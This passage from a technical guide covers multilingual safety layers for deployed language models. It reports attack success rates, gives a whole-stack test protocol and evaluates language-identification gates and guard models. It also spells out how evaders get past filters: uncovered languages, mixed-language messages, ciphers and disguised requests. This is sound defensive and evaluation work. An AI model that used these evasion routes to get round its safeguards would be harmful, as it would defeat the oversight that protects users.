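| Qwen3.5 9B | 41.1% | 10.7% | 45.0% | 32.7% |
| TigerLLM 9B | 30.1% | 26.7% | 19.4% | 19.4% |

On average, the defence removed about a third of successful attacks in English and a fifth in Bangla. Success rates in the two languages ended up only a percentage point apart, because the rate in Bangla had started lower. With Qwen3.5 9B, however, attacks in Bangla succeeded slightly more often than in English before the defence was added, and three times as often afterwards.

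The classifier caught 89% of the attacks in its own test, yet successful attacks fell by a third or less. Much of the difference is because the notice was only a warning, which a model can ignore. If the system had blocked everything the classifier flagged, the success rate might have fallen to about 3%, assuming that the missed attacks were no more effective than the others. But it would also have blocked about 11% of harmless texts, based on the classifier's reported precision and recall.

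The attacks and the Bangla translations were machine-generated from templates. The classifier was trained on the same kind of material, so it may do worse against attacks that people write. The defence also had no output filter.

An October 2026 search of arXiv found no study that measures an input filter, a protected model and an output filter together, language by language. The search covered only arXiv, so such a study may exist elsewhere. Until one appears, operators can get a figure like the 12% in the worked example only by running their own test.

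Combining published results for the separate layers is a poor substitute for testing the whole stack. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that guards transfer to other languages differently when judging requests than when judging answers. Results can also vary widely between sets of requests. In its looser setting, the 8B version of Qwen3Guard had an F1 of 0.84 on one multilingual set and 0.52 on another. An operator who multiplied the first figure, for the input filter, by an answer score for the output filter would be combining results from tests that have little in common.

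### A test protocol for the whole stack

A test of the stack uses the same harmful requests in every language and records what each layer does with them.

1. Fix the versions, settings and order of the layers, and decide in advance how to count a request that a layer escalates to a person.
2. Take from the coverage map the main languages of the service and every row with a gap or an unknown filter.
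3. Prepare harmful and harmless requests that speakers have checked. Keep requests that speakers wrote themselves as a separate set.
4. Run every request with the filters off, to find out what the model does alone.
5. Run the set again with every layer recording its verdict but none blocking, so that the log shows which layers fail on the same request.
6. Run the set through the stack as deployed. Then ask testers who speak the languages to try to get past it, and report their results separately.
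7. Grade the answers, and let speakers overrule the automated grader, as the joint testing exercise in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) did.

Yang's experience suggests that the first step matters. Five of the study's conclusions reversed depending on whether an escalation to a person counted as a catch or a miss. If nobody reviews escalated requests in the language concerned, an escalation that lets the request continue is a miss. The provider also served a different version of one judge from the one requested in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those, the change showed only in the version recorded with each call, so the log should include both the version requested and the version served.

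When the input filter blocks a request in normal operation, the model never sees it, so nobody learns whether the model would have refused. The fifth step reveals that by having every layer judge every request. If the filters only pass or block text, the fifth step should also predict the result of the sixth, apart from random variation. A large difference would mean that the layers affect one another or that the test environment doesn't match the deployed system.

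#### Which layer stopped each request

For each request, the log needs the language of the request and of the reply, each layer's verdict, and the first layer that stopped it. An invented test of the stack from the worked example might produce this log:

| Outcome | English | Uncovered language |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter stopped the request | 3,800 | 120 |
| Model gave no usable harmful answer | 190 | 108 |
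| Output filter stopped the answer | 9 | 36 |
| Harmful answer reached the user | 1 | 36 |
| Total | 4,000 | 300 |

The bypass rate is the fourth row divided by the total, which is 0.025% in English and 12% in the uncovered language. Dividing each row by the number of requests that earlier layers had not stopped gives the rate for each layer. In the uncovered language, for example, the output filter received 72 harmful answers and stopped half of them.

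If a log records only that a request was blocked, testers can credit the wrong layer. This problem arose in *EnigmaForge* (2026), a benchmark that measures ability with questions hidden in stories. A provider's filter blocked 585 of 600 attempts to put questions to Claude Fable 5.1, and one more failed for technical reasons. On the 14 that got through, the model scored between 0.91 and 1.00. Counting the blocked attempts as wrong answers would have given a very capable model a very low score. In a safety test, the same confusion can make the model look safer than it is. If the input filter blocks nearly everything in English, the operator may think the model is refusing and expect it to refuse in a language where the filter is unreliable.

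The log also helps the operator decide what to repair. If a better input filter cut its failure rate in the uncovered language from 60% to 20%, the chain rule predicts that the stack's bypass rate would fall from 12% to 4%, but only if the extra requests it catches are no easier for the later layers to catch than the ones it still misses. Yang found that an extra pack of rules reduced the rule layer's misses from 13.9% to 11.1% of harmful actions but caught no action that any combination of three judges had missed. The operator can check for this kind of overlap in the log from the fifth step before paying for an upgrade.

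#### How many requests each language needs

A measured rate should come with an interval, and low rates need one suited to them. Alotaibi and Ahmed use the Wilson interval. For a measured rate p in n requests, its 95% limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

| Harmful requests in the language | Interval if 12% get through | Upper limit if none gets through |
|---|---|---|
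| 100 | 7.0% to 19.8% | 3.7% |
| 300 | 8.8% to 16.2% | 1.3% |
| 1,000 | 10.1% to 14.2% | 0.4% |

Three hundred requests are enough to show that a language has a serious problem, but showing that a language is safe takes more requests. With a true rate of 0.025%, as in the English half of the example, a test of 1,000 requests would most likely find no bypasses, and the operator could claim only that the rate is probably below 0.4%. These intervals also assume that the requests are all different, not variants of a few.

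An operator who accepts a bypass rate of at most 2% should compare that limit with the upper end of the confidence interval. A language with no bypasses in 100 requests would fail, because the rate could still be 3.7%. With no bypasses in 300 requests, it would pass.

#### The worst language beside the mean

The mean bypass rate, weighted by each language's traffic, estimates how much harm the service lets through if harmful attempts are spread across languages in the same way as ordinary use. Evaders may choose languages differently, so the results should also report the worst language separately, with its interval and the number of languages tested. The comparison should include English because some of the models Zhang and colleagues tested were less safe in English than in low-resource languages.

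When an operator tests many languages, the highest measured bypass rate will tend to be too high, partly by chance. If a stack had a true bypass rate of 5% in each of 40 languages and the operator sent 100 requests in each, there would be about a two-in-three chance that at least one language showed 10% or more. Retesting the worst few languages with fresh requests removes most of this error, and the second result is the one to publish.

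A rate per attempt also understates what a persistent evader can do. At 12% per attempt, someone who made ten independent attempts would have a 72% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Repeated attempts at the same task are seldom independent, so the real figure for one task could be well below 72%. The operator can measure it by counting the tasks on which testers succeeded at least once within a fixed number of tries.

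## Using language identification as a gate

When a test shows a high bypass rate in some language, the operator may need months to improve the filters. In the meantime, a language gate can keep poorly filtered requests away from the protected model. Language identification software estimates the language of each message, and the service then answers the message as usual, sends it by another route or declines it, depending on the language. The gate doesn't check whether the message is harmful. It relies on the identifier and the coverage map, so an error in either can let a harmful request through or turn an ordinary user away.

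### How software identifies a language

Most identifiers work from patterns of letters and don't need to understand the text. GlotLID, the program that Mukherjee and colleagues used to check models' sentences, is one of these. It uses fastText, an open-source text classifier. As Kargaran, Imani and colleagues explain in *GlotLID* (2023), it turns a text into scores in four steps:

1. It breaks the words into overlapping sequences of two to five characters. "Water" contains "wa", "ate" and "ater", among others.
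2. It looks up 256 numbers for each sequence, which it learned in training, and averages them over the whole text.
3. It combines those averages with a set of weights for each language, which gives every language a raw score.
4. It converts the raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

The last step uses a formula called softmax:

probability of language L = e^(raw score of L) ÷ sum of e^(raw score) over all the languages

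If three languages have raw scores of 4, 2 and 1, their probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%.

A language identification program's probabilities must add up to 1 across the languages it knows, even when the text is in none of them. The usual remedy is a confidence threshold. If no language reaches a probability of, say, 0.5, the program labels the text "undetermined".

Other identifiers use more elaborate neural networks. Google's CLD3 feeds sequences of one to three characters into a small network. AfroLID, which identifies African languages, uses a transformer (the kind of network behind large language models) and runs more slowly than fastText.

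The set of languages a gate supports can matter more than the type of network it uses. Kargaran and colleagues compared CLD3 with their own program on the languages both support, first with only those languages in the test and then with every language in the test set. The table gives the average F1 on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Test text | Program | Only shared languages present | All languages present |
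|---|---|---|---|
| Translated Wikimedia sentences | CLD3 | 95.2 | 75.3 |
| Translated Wikimedia sentences | GlotLID | 98.3 | 97.8 |
| Universal Declaration of Human Rights | CLD3 | 92.2 | 54.4 |
| Universal Declaration of Human Rights | GlotLID | 95.2 | 86.8 |

CLD3 lost far more because it supports about 100 languages and had to label text in any other language as one of them. A gate works under the harder condition, since an evader can write in any language. These results are for the first version of GlotLID, and its own developers ran the comparison.

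### How accurate identifiers are now

Accuracy varies by language and kind of text. In *OpenLID-v3*, Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues (2026) tested a newer fastText program that can identify 194 languages. The table shows the share of texts in each language that the program labelled correctly.

| Language | Text | Correctly labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish | Professionally translated sentences | 99.9% |
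| Swedish | Noisy sentences from Wikipedia | 93.3% |
| Norwegian (Bokmål, the main written form) | Professionally translated sentences | 96.8% |
| Norwegian (Bokmål) | Noisy sentences from Wikipedia | 83.2% |
| Croatian | Parliamentary debates | 79.2% |
| Croatian | Twitter users | 54.5% |
| Serbian in Latin letters | Parliamentary debates | 53.8% |
| Serbian in Latin letters | Twitter users | 30.9% |

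The Twitter test had only 22 Croatian and 94 Serbian users, so its results for those languages are rough. Most of the errors were mix-ups among Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian, whose speakers can largely understand one another. Still, the program did much worse on informal writing than on edited sentences, and messages to a chat assistant are often informal.

A language identifier that does well on one test may do worse on another. The first version of GlotLID scored 99.9 for North Azerbaijani on the Wikimedia sentences and 74.3 on the human rights text. For Amharic, which has its own script, it scored almost 100 on both.

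*CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) checked whether such tests reflect real web pages. More than 80 annotators labelled lines of web text in 109 languages, and the researchers ran eight popular identifiers on those lines and on five existing test sets. They concluded that the existing tests overestimate accuracy on web text for many languages, and that no identifier did well on every kind of text. Their own test may also be too easy. They used existing identifiers to select pages so that they could find enough text in rare languages, which means that text those identifiers can't recognise was unlikely to be included.

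The language of short messages is even harder to identify, and published averages tend to leave these messages out. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues dropped lines of fewer than ten characters because identifying their language wasn't a meaningful task. Kargaran and colleagues discarded the shortest 35% of sentences in each language of the human rights text, some of which were only article numbers. An operator therefore has to measure accuracy by message length on the service's own traffic, for instance for messages of under 10, 10 to 50 and over 50 characters.

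### The gate, step by step

A gate can run in front of the input filter and again in front of the output filter.

1. Split the message into passages, such as lines or sentences, and identify the language and script of each.
2. Look up each result in the coverage map, in the column for the filter that will read the text.
3. Apply the confidence threshold. Treat a passage as uncovered if the identifier isn't sure enough that a covered language is present.
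4. Choose a route for the whole message according to its least covered passage.
5. When the model has answered, repeat the first three steps on the reply, using the output filter's column.
6. Log the scores, the route and the versions of the identifier and the map.

In the third step, the gate only has to determine whether the filter covers the text's language, not exactly which language it is. Kargaran and colleagues add up the probabilities of a language's varieties to get a probability for the language as a whole. A gate can likewise add up the probabilities of all the languages the filter covers to get the probability that the text is in one of them. Suppose the filter covers Danish, Norwegian and an invented language A, but not A's close relative B.

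| Message | Main scores | Threshold of 0.5 on the highest score | Threshold of 0.8 on the covered total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Danish 0.46, Norwegian 0.44 | Undetermined | Total 0.90, serve |
| Second | A 0.55, B 0.42 | Labelled A, serve | Total 0.55, don't serve as usual |

With the first rule, the gate would stop a Danish speaker because Danish looks like Norwegian, and would serve a message that has a 42% chance of being in an uncovered language. The covered total avoids both mistakes. It can't help when the identifier doesn't include the message's language, because the identifier may give nearly all the probability to a covered language.

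A service should set the threshold using its own messages. On test text from the same sources as its training data, GlotLID's probabilities mostly matched how often it was right, except at some low scores. On other text, labels given a probability of 0.8 could be right much more or less than 80% of the time.

#### The four routes

| Route | When it suits | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Serve | The filter covers every passage | The message goes through the usual layers |
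| Reroute | The filter doesn't cover the language, but a tested alternative does | A translator or another guard prepares or judges the text |
| Apply a stricter rule | No tested filter is available, but part of the service carries little risk | The service offers fewer functions |
| Decline | Even the limited service would be too risky | The user learns why and where to get help |

The operator also has to decide what happens when the identifier fails or its result conflicts with other information. Letting the message skip the filter, as Model Armor once did, would leave a gap. A safer default is to treat the language as undetermined and send the message through one of the restricted routes.

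#### Checking the reply

The reply may be in a different language from the request, so only a language check on the reply can show whether the output filter covers it. If the filter doesn't cover that language, the service can withhold the answer, translate it for the filter, or have the model rewrite it in a covered language.

Language identification needs enough text to work on, so a service that streams its answers has to hold back at least the opening and keep checking as the model writes.

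### X-Guard as a worked design

Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025), in *X-Guard*, built a guard around language routing. It has three modules:

1. The detection module identifies the language and flags messages that mix languages. It sends English straight to the safety module and everything else to translation.
2. The translation module turns the text into English. It translates a mixed message piece by piece.
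3. The safety module, a model with 3 billion parameters, writes a short assessment of the English text, then a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" and a category of harm.

This process never declines a message because of its language. It reroutes every message that isn't in English, as in the "reroute" row of the table above.

For translation, Upadhayay and Behzadan started from mBART-50, an open model that could already translate 49 languages into English, and trained it to handle 132. They used a collection of harmful and harmless text because they suspected that ordinary translation models had been trained on little harmful material and might mistranslate it. Translations from the new languages were still worse, with an average score of 19.1 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 39.7 for the languages mBART-50 already supported.

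In a test of 500 texts, each in all 132 languages, the guard's verdicts were correct 97.2% of the time in English and 70.4% across all the languages. Upadhayay and Behzadan traced the low scores in several languages to failed translations. Since the safety module always receives English text, most of the 27-point drop probably comes from text lost or changed before it reached that module.

The table compares the accuracy of X-Guard with that of the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3, which reads the original text.

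| Language | X-Guard | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 97.2% | 92.4% |
| Hindi | 85.0% | 72.8% |
| German | 82.8% | 79.0% |
| Portuguese | 81.6% | 80.2% |
| Thai | 81.0% | 75.0% |
| Italian | 73.1% | 80.4% |
| Spanish | 70.8% | 80.6% |
| French | 70.4% | 87.2% |

In French, Spanish and Italian, translating first did worse than running a guard on the original text. An operator should therefore translate only the languages where a test shows that it helps, not every language except English. The comparison also somewhat favours X-Guard, because the same panel of automated judges labelled both X-Guard's training data and the test. X-Guard had therefore learned the panel's standard, while Llama Guard 3 had not.

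X-Guard correctly classified 83% of 100 mixed-language messages, half of them harmful, while Llama Guard 3 correctly classified 62%. The 95% Wilson intervals are 74.5% to 89.1% and 52.2% to 70.9%, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. But all the messages followed one template, and a module that detects that pattern may do less well on ordinary bilingual writing.

Upadhayay and Behzadan call the system a proof of concept that needs more training and calibration before production use, and acknowledge that translation adds another point of failure. Writing about multilingual systems in general, Mukherjee and colleagues go further and argue that translation can never be an appropriate general solution, however good it becomes.

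X-Guard's accuracy figures combine missed harm with false alarms and leave out the protected model, so they can't be used to estimate how much a gate would lower a stack's bypass rate. The chain rule gives a rough estimate. In the earlier worked example, 12% of harmful requests in the uncovered language got past all three layers. If a gate declined 95% of the requests in that language, and the other 5% were as hard to stop as the rest, the rate would fall to 0.05 × 12%, or 0.6%. An operator can measure the actual reduction by running the whole-stack test twice, once with the gate on and once with it off.

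### Where identification goes wrong

A language identification error matters only if it changes whether the gate treats the message's language as one the filter covers. Confusing two languages that the filter handles equally well does no harm.

**Short texts.** A name or a date can look the same in many languages. Fedorova and colleagues found that names, dates and foreign words often caused identification errors in Scandinavian text, and that short web texts were the hardest. Blocking every short message would make a chat service unusable, because people constantly type things like "ok" or a street name. The gate can instead apply the conversation's existing status to a short message and identify the language again once there is more text. It should run this check on the short messages joined together, since several harmless-looking fragments may form one request.

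**Mixed languages.** An identifier normally gives a text a single label. In the Norwegian data, two documents mixed languages, and both programs labelled each with its main language. Splitting a message into passages helps when the languages alternate by sentence, but not much when they alternate within a sentence, because the pieces are too short to identify. The operator can add a label for mixed text, with its own row in the coverage map, and train or buy an identifier that recognises such text.

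**Writing in another script.** An earlier version of OpenLID covered Serbian only in Cyrillic, although many people write it in Latin letters. It labelled Serbian in Latin letters as Bosnian or Croatian, and in one large web collection, half of the text labelled Bosnian was Serbian. GlotLID had no Cherokee script in its Cherokee training data, and it confused text in that script with Mandarin.

Even a correct language label can cause the gate to err if it omits the script. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open moderation systems in eleven languages. The more capable systems were better at telling hateful text from harmless lookalikes in nine of the languages, but they stayed close to chance on Hindi written in Latin letters. If the identifier labels that text only as "Hindi", the gate will look up the wrong row of the map.

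**Closely related languages.** Some texts are valid in more than one language or written form. When a Norwegian speaker relabelled a set of samples in Nynorsk, the less common written form of Norwegian, 40% were also valid Bokmål. A filter that covers only one of two closely related languages may also work on the other, so the operator should test it on the other before letting the gate separate them.

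**Languages missing from the identifier.** Fedorova and colleagues describe a "trash bin" effect, in which unfamiliar text collects under one label. OpenLID's second version labelled 31% of a set of supposedly Occitan samples as Ligurian, a language of north-western Italy. The set included translations in Francoprovençal, a related language that the program had no label for. Their newer version has an extra label for text that isn't a language at all, such as computer code. This reduces the problem, but the program often gives that label to colloquial, ungrammatical writing too, so a gate that declined everything under it would turn away people who type carelessly.

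The most dangerous mistake is to label an uncovered language as English, since English usually has the best coverage and the fewest restrictions. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues used a fast identifier to remove stray lines of English from their data, but had to exempt five languages because it mislabeled too many lines in those languages as English.

#### Raising the threshold or adding a second identifier

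A higher confidence threshold reduces wrong labels but leaves more texts undetermined. For GlotLID on the human rights text, a threshold of 0.5 cut the average false positive rate (the share of texts in other languages that wrongly received a given label) from 0.15% to 0.07%. It also lowered the average F1 from 75.0 to 73.4, because the program left unlabelled some texts it had previously identified correctly.

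Requiring two identifiers to agree has a similar effect. On the parliamentary debates, requiring agreement between OpenLID-v3 and GlotLID cut the share of other texts wrongly labelled as Latin-script Serbian from 1.9% to 0.3%, but it also cut the share of Serbian texts correctly labelled from 53.8% to 28.8%. On the Twitter data, the two identifiers did not agree on any user's language, so a gate that required them to name the same language would have stopped everyone. A gate that only required both to name a covered language would be much less restrictive.

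### What the errors cost

Suppose a service receives a million messages, 2% of them in languages that its filters don't cover. The gate catches 95% of those and wrongly stops 0.5% of the rest.

| | Stopped | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovered languages | 19,000 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Covered languages | 4,900 | 975,100 | 980,000 |
| All messages | 23,900 | 976,100 | 1,000,000 |

About one in five stopped messages (4,900 of 23,900) was in a covered language and should have gone through. That share rises sharply as uncovered languages become rarer. If they made up only 0.2% of messages, the same gate would stop 1,900 messages correctly and 4,990 wrongly, so nearly three-quarters of its stops would be mistakes.

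Language identification has this problem wherever one group of languages is much larger than another. Fedorova and colleagues cite an identifier with a median F1 of 98 on benchmark text. When people checked the collections it had gathered from the web, a median of 5% of the text was in the right language.

Wrong stops also tend to fall on particular groups. Suppose 4,000 of the 4,900 are among the 10,000 messages in one covered language, which closely resembles an uncovered one. The overall rate is still 0.5%, but speakers of the covered language lose 40% of their messages, while everyone else loses fewer than one in a thousand.

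#### Why the average doesn't hold for an evader

The 95% catch rate applies to the mix of messages that people happened to send, but an evader can send a different mix. Suppose 1,000 of the 20,000 messages in uncovered languages also contain some text in a covered language, and the gate does badly on those.

| Messages in uncovered languages | Total | Caught | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One language only | 19,000 | 18,800 | 98.9% |
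| Mixed with a covered language | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| All | 20,000 | 19,000 | 95% |

Someone who sends only the second kind of message gets past the gate 80% of the time, compared with an average of 5%. If the rest of the stack lets through 12% of harmful requests in either kind of message, this person succeeds 9.6% of the time, compared with an average of 0.6%. The gate removes almost all the risk from ordinary traffic but only a fifth of the risk from this person.

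Trying again also helps an evader more than the average suggests. A classifier like fastText gives the same text the same scores every time, so a message that gets through once will get through again until the operator changes the gate. An evader who sees a clear notice that a language is unsupported knows at once that the attempt has failed. But hiding the reason would mainly hurt ordinary users, who need it to find another way to get help.

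The operator should therefore test the gate separately on each kind of difficult text and judge it by the lowest catch rate as well as the average. A stricter gate also stops more messages that it should let through. If a higher threshold raised the catch rate for mixed messages to 70% and left the other catch rates unchanged, the gate would correctly stop 19,500 messages. If the rate of wrong stops also rose to 2%, the gate would wrongly stop 19,600 messages.

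### Declining or serving an uncovered language

Mukherjee and colleagues argue that a model should openly refuse when it can't reliably support a language, because a fluent but poor answer hides the failure from the user. They say the refusal should come with a fallback, such as suggesting a better-supported language, asking the user to clarify or directing them to a person. They also want providers to publish their rules for refusing by language. They present this approach as a way to reduce harm and acknowledge that it doesn't fully replace the ability to work in the language.

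Their argument is strongest for languages the model handles poorly. In a coverage gap, by contrast, most people who write in the language want something harmless and would have received a useful answer, so they lose more when the service declines their requests.

The people a gate shuts out are often those who already get the worst service, and declining their whole language also blocks all their harmless messages. If an operator counted a language as covered only when the system could separate hateful from harmless text as well as individual native speakers, the gate would decline almost every message. Sabadin and colleagues made that comparison, and 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language fell short.

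But serving people without working safeguards can hurt the same communities. Sabadin and colleagues cite a human rights assessment, commissioned by Facebook, which concluded that before 2018 the company hadn't done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar. They also cite an Amnesty International report that Meta's moderation failed to respond properly to content targeting Tigrayans during the war in northern Ethiopia. Both cases involve social networks, where one post can reach many people. A chat assistant's private answer usually reaches fewer, so these cases support caution with public or automated posting more than they support declining all conversation.

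The fallback also has to be one the user can use. Suggesting that users write in English helps only those who know English, and referring them to a person works only if that person speaks their language. If the operator can offer neither a language the user knows nor staff who can help, the fallback is no better than a plain refusal.

#### Limits by task or risk

An operator can limit what a service does in a language its filters don't cover, rather than refuse every request. Mukherjee and colleagues raise the possibility of refusals that depend on the task, because a model may follow instructions in a language it writes badly. Refusals could also depend on risk. A bank's assistant might give opening hours and explain how to block a lost card in any language the model handles well, but make payments only in languages its filters cover.

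A guard can't reliably judge which requests are risky in a language it reads poorly, so relying on its judgment would fail for the same reason as the filter. The limits should therefore apply to functions that the software can switch off without interpreting the message. The operator can disable tools, block public posting, or have the assistant choose from answers that staff have already approved and translated. A free-form conversation is harder to limit this way, since nearly any harmful text could appear in it.

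In the example above, the gate stopped 23,900 messages. If four in five of them needed only the low-risk functions, the service would turn away the other 4,780. Most of the 4,900 messages that the gate stopped by mistake would also get an approved answer instead of an outright refusal, assuming a similar share of them needed only those functions.

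## Widening filter coverage and keeping the layers matched

Sometimes an operator has to serve a language that its filters don't cover, because the law requires it or because many customers speak nothing else. A gate can temporarily reduce the risk, and translating messages for the existing filter helps in some languages. But to close the gap, the operator has to make the filters reliable in every language in which the protected model is capable. A change to the filters is an improvement only if it lowers the bypass rate in the uncovered language without blocking many harmless messages there.

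### Guards trained for more languages

CREST, a guard from December 2025, relies on similarities between languages. Bansal and Mishra (2025) started from XLM-R, an open model that converts text in 100 languages into lists of numbers. They translated one set of requests into all 100 languages, averaged the model's numbers for each language, and grouped languages with similar averages into eight clusters. They then trained the guard on only 13 languages, choosing one or two with plenty of data from each cluster.

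The guard's larger version averaged an F1 of 84.8 in 11 low-resource languages it had never trained on, compared with 86.3 in English. A separate experiment supports the idea that training on one language can substitute for training on a related one. A version trained only on Hindi scored 83.9 in Assamese, a language of north-eastern India, compared with 84.7 for a version trained on Assamese.

These scores make the guard look better than it is. At least two of the six test sets, HarmBench and StrongReject, contain only harmful requests, which inflates F1. The English score of 86.9 on HarmBench means the guard caught about 77% of the requests. All the non-English versions of these tests are also machine translations. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, which Bansal and Mishra describe as naturally collected, the larger version of the guard scored 56.8, while PolyGuard scored 75.7. An operator should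 therefore mark CREST's 100 languages as "documented" on the coverage map and test the ones that matter.

SEALGuard, from July 2025, starts from a model that already knows the languages. Shan and colleagues took SeaLLM, an open model for Southeast Asian languages with 7 billion parameters, and trained it as a guard with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This method leaves the model's existing weights W unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

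new weights = W + AB

If W is a square matrix 3,584 numbers wide, it has about 12.8 million numbers. With the rank of 8 that the researchers used, A and B together have 57,344, so training takes little compute and the model keeps most of its earlier abilities.

Before training on 14,800 prompts in English and nine other languages, SeaLLM caught only 15% of unsafe prompts. Afterwards it caught 97%, and 99% of its flags were correct. Those figures imply that it flagged about 0.6% of the safe prompts. Knowing a language makes a model easier to train as a guard in that language, but evidently isn't enough by itself.

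The training set contained no translations of the test prompts, but it included all ten languages, so the results don't show how SEALGuard would do in a language outside those ten. The safe prompts also came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, while the plain unsafe prompts came from a different collection. The guard may have partly learned to tell the collections apart.

*HaloGuard 1.0*, from July 2026, describes a guard that checks only requests and covers 46 languages. For each kind of harm, its makers generated a harmful request and a harmless one with the same topic and vocabulary, such as one about committing arson and one about investigating it. They translated both into other languages. An earlier design translated only the harmful requests, and the guard flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today".

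The table shows the results of the larger version, which has 4 billion parameters, in the makers' multilingual test.

| Language group | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed | Harmful share of training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 16.1% | 0.3% | 45.4% |
| European and Semitic | 12.7% | 1.3% | 26.7% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 17.6% | 1.9% | 25.4% |
| Arabic script | 17.8% | 2.6% | 27.7% |
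| Indic | 60.7% | 9.3% | 28.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 52.6% | 12.0% | 30.1% |

In the last two groups, the guard blocks more than half of the harmless requests, so it stops evaders largely by blocking ordinary speakers too. *HaloGuard 1.0* attributes this partly to a small share of harmful training examples, but its own figures don't support that, because the three groups above had an even smaller share and did much better.

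The test reports no results for the seven African languages the guard is meant to cover. For Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba, the makers also switched off the automated check that translations had kept the harmful intent of the original. In an Amharic trial, that check had rejected 29 of 30 translations that other checks, including a manual review, found accurate. Operators therefore need to run their own tests on these languages more than on any others on the list.

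#### Disguised requests in other languages

HaloGuard's English training data include harmful requests disguised in more than 60 ways, such as role-play, claims of authority and research pretexts. Its makers did not translate these examples, because the wording was specific to English and the labels were less certain. They translated a smaller set of handwritten examples, some with an invented persona, and varied the formatting of translated requests.

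The guard's training data therefore contains many disguised requests in English and many plain harmful requests in Hindi, but few disguised requests in Hindi. The guard might combine what it learned from the first two groups to catch disguised requests in Hindi, or it might miss them. It might also block a harmless role-play in Hindi, because the harmless examples with the same disguises were left in English too. It might misjudge mixed-language requests as well, because every translated example is in a single language.

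An operator can measure this by testing plain and disguised versions of the same requests in both languages. Suppose disguising the requests lowers recall from 95% to 90% in English and from 90% to 60% in Hindi. The disguise alone explains about 5 points of the 30-point drop in Hindi. The other 25 come from the combination of disguise and language, which separate tests of each would not have shown.

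### Guards that share the protected model's knowledge

Even a guard that covers 100 languages may cover fewer than the protected model, since GPT-5.4 wrote recognisable sentences in 134. One way to match their coverage is to build the guard from the protected model. The operator can train a copy of the model as a guard; SEALGuard is a copy of SeaLLM trained this way. Another option, which takes less compute, is a probe, a small classifier that reads the numbers the protected model computes while it processes a request.

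Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, built such a probe for Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. A language model processes text in a series of steps, also called layers, and the researchers looked for the one where a sentence and its translation produced the most similar numbers. They scored each with this formula:

U-Score = average similarity of sentences that are translations of each other − average similarity of sentences that are not

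The score was highest about two-thirds of the way through the model. Verma and colleagues then trained a small network on the numbers from that point, using 2,800 English examples translated into other languages and ciphers (simple codes for writing English). They trained on only half of the 73 languages and ciphers.

The probe averaged 86.2% accuracy across 53 natural languages. It also beat versions of PolyGuard and DuoGuard retrained on the same languages as the probe, when all three were tested on languages none of them had trained on. The probe is fast because the protected model has already done most of the computing, but it works only if the operator can read the model's internal numbers. That rules out most models that companies offer only through an online service.

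Across the 20 ciphers, accuracy was only 73.1%. The U-Score was also much lower, which suggests that the model was worse at connecting the coded text with its meaning. A probe can't recover information that the model never computed.

#### Whether the model registers the harm

How much protection a probe adds depends on why the model complied. Earlier work cited in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (Balani and Panda, 2026) found that a model can internally represent a request as harmful and still answer it. A probe could stop such a request. If the model doesn't represent the request as harmful, its refusals and the probe are likely to fail together, so the probe adds little protection.

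Balani and Panda also describe a study of 23 languages by Aziz and colleagues (2026) that supports using probes. In low-resource languages, harmful requests could be distinguished from harmless ones using the models' internal numbers almost as well as in English, although refusals fell from 87.9% to 43.9%. Aziz and colleagues concluded that the models still detected harm but the decision threshold was wrong.

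Balani and Panda suspected that the harmless requests in that study had been too easy to recognise. They trained a probe on English and tested it in nine other languages, first with unrelated harmless instructions and then with harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. The table shows some of the results for one model, Qwen2.5 7B, as AUROC, the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

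| Language | Unrelated harmless requests | Look-alike harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Arabic | 1.000 | 0.961 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

With look-alike requests, the probe performed close to chance in Amharic. A second model, Aya Expanse 8B, gave similar results. The unrelated instructions came from Alpaca, which is also the source of SEALGuard's safe prompts. Request length alone distinguished these instructions from the harmful requests better than chance.

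Poor translation probably isn't the main cause. An automatic check rated the Telugu and Vietnamese translations about equally, but the score fell by 0.208 in Telugu and by only 0.019 in Vietnamese. The models split words into many more tokens in some languages, which accounted for roughly half of the effect. Hindi was an exception, because it had about as many tokens per word as Amharic on Qwen but its score fell much less. Nine languages are too few to settle the cause.

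The exact figures need confirming because the paper at one point describes its "harmful" look-alike requests as safe, contradicting its own labels. The probe was also trained only on English, so one trained on many languages, like OMNIGUARD, might do better. An operator using a probe should test it with harmless look-alike requests in each language and keep a separately trained guard alongside it.

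### Output filters and the language of the reply

An output filter often needs to see the request to judge the answer. A reply such as "yes, about twenty of them" may be harmless after one question and dangerous after another. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes a guard from Alibaba that was trained on data in 25 languages and can judge a request, an answer or the two together. Its larger version had an average F1 across languages of 79.2 for answers on PolyGuard's multilingual test and 88.4 on RTP-LX, a multilingual set of toxic text.

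A filter that reads the request and the answer together has to handle both languages. If a user writes in an uncovered language and the model answers in English, a filter that reads only the answer works in a language it covers. Adding the request could make it less reliable, since Demirkiran and Ernstberger found that some agent guards changed their verdicts when only the language of the request changed. The operator should test the filter with and without the request, for each pair of request and answer languages the service allows.

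The operator can also limit the model's replies to languages the output filter covers. In the earlier worked example, the output filter passed half of the harmful answers in the uncovered language but only 10% of those in English. If the model had to answer in English, the bypass rate for requests in the uncovered language would also fall by a factor of five, from 12% to 2.4%. This assumes the filter does as well on these English answers as on answers to English requests.

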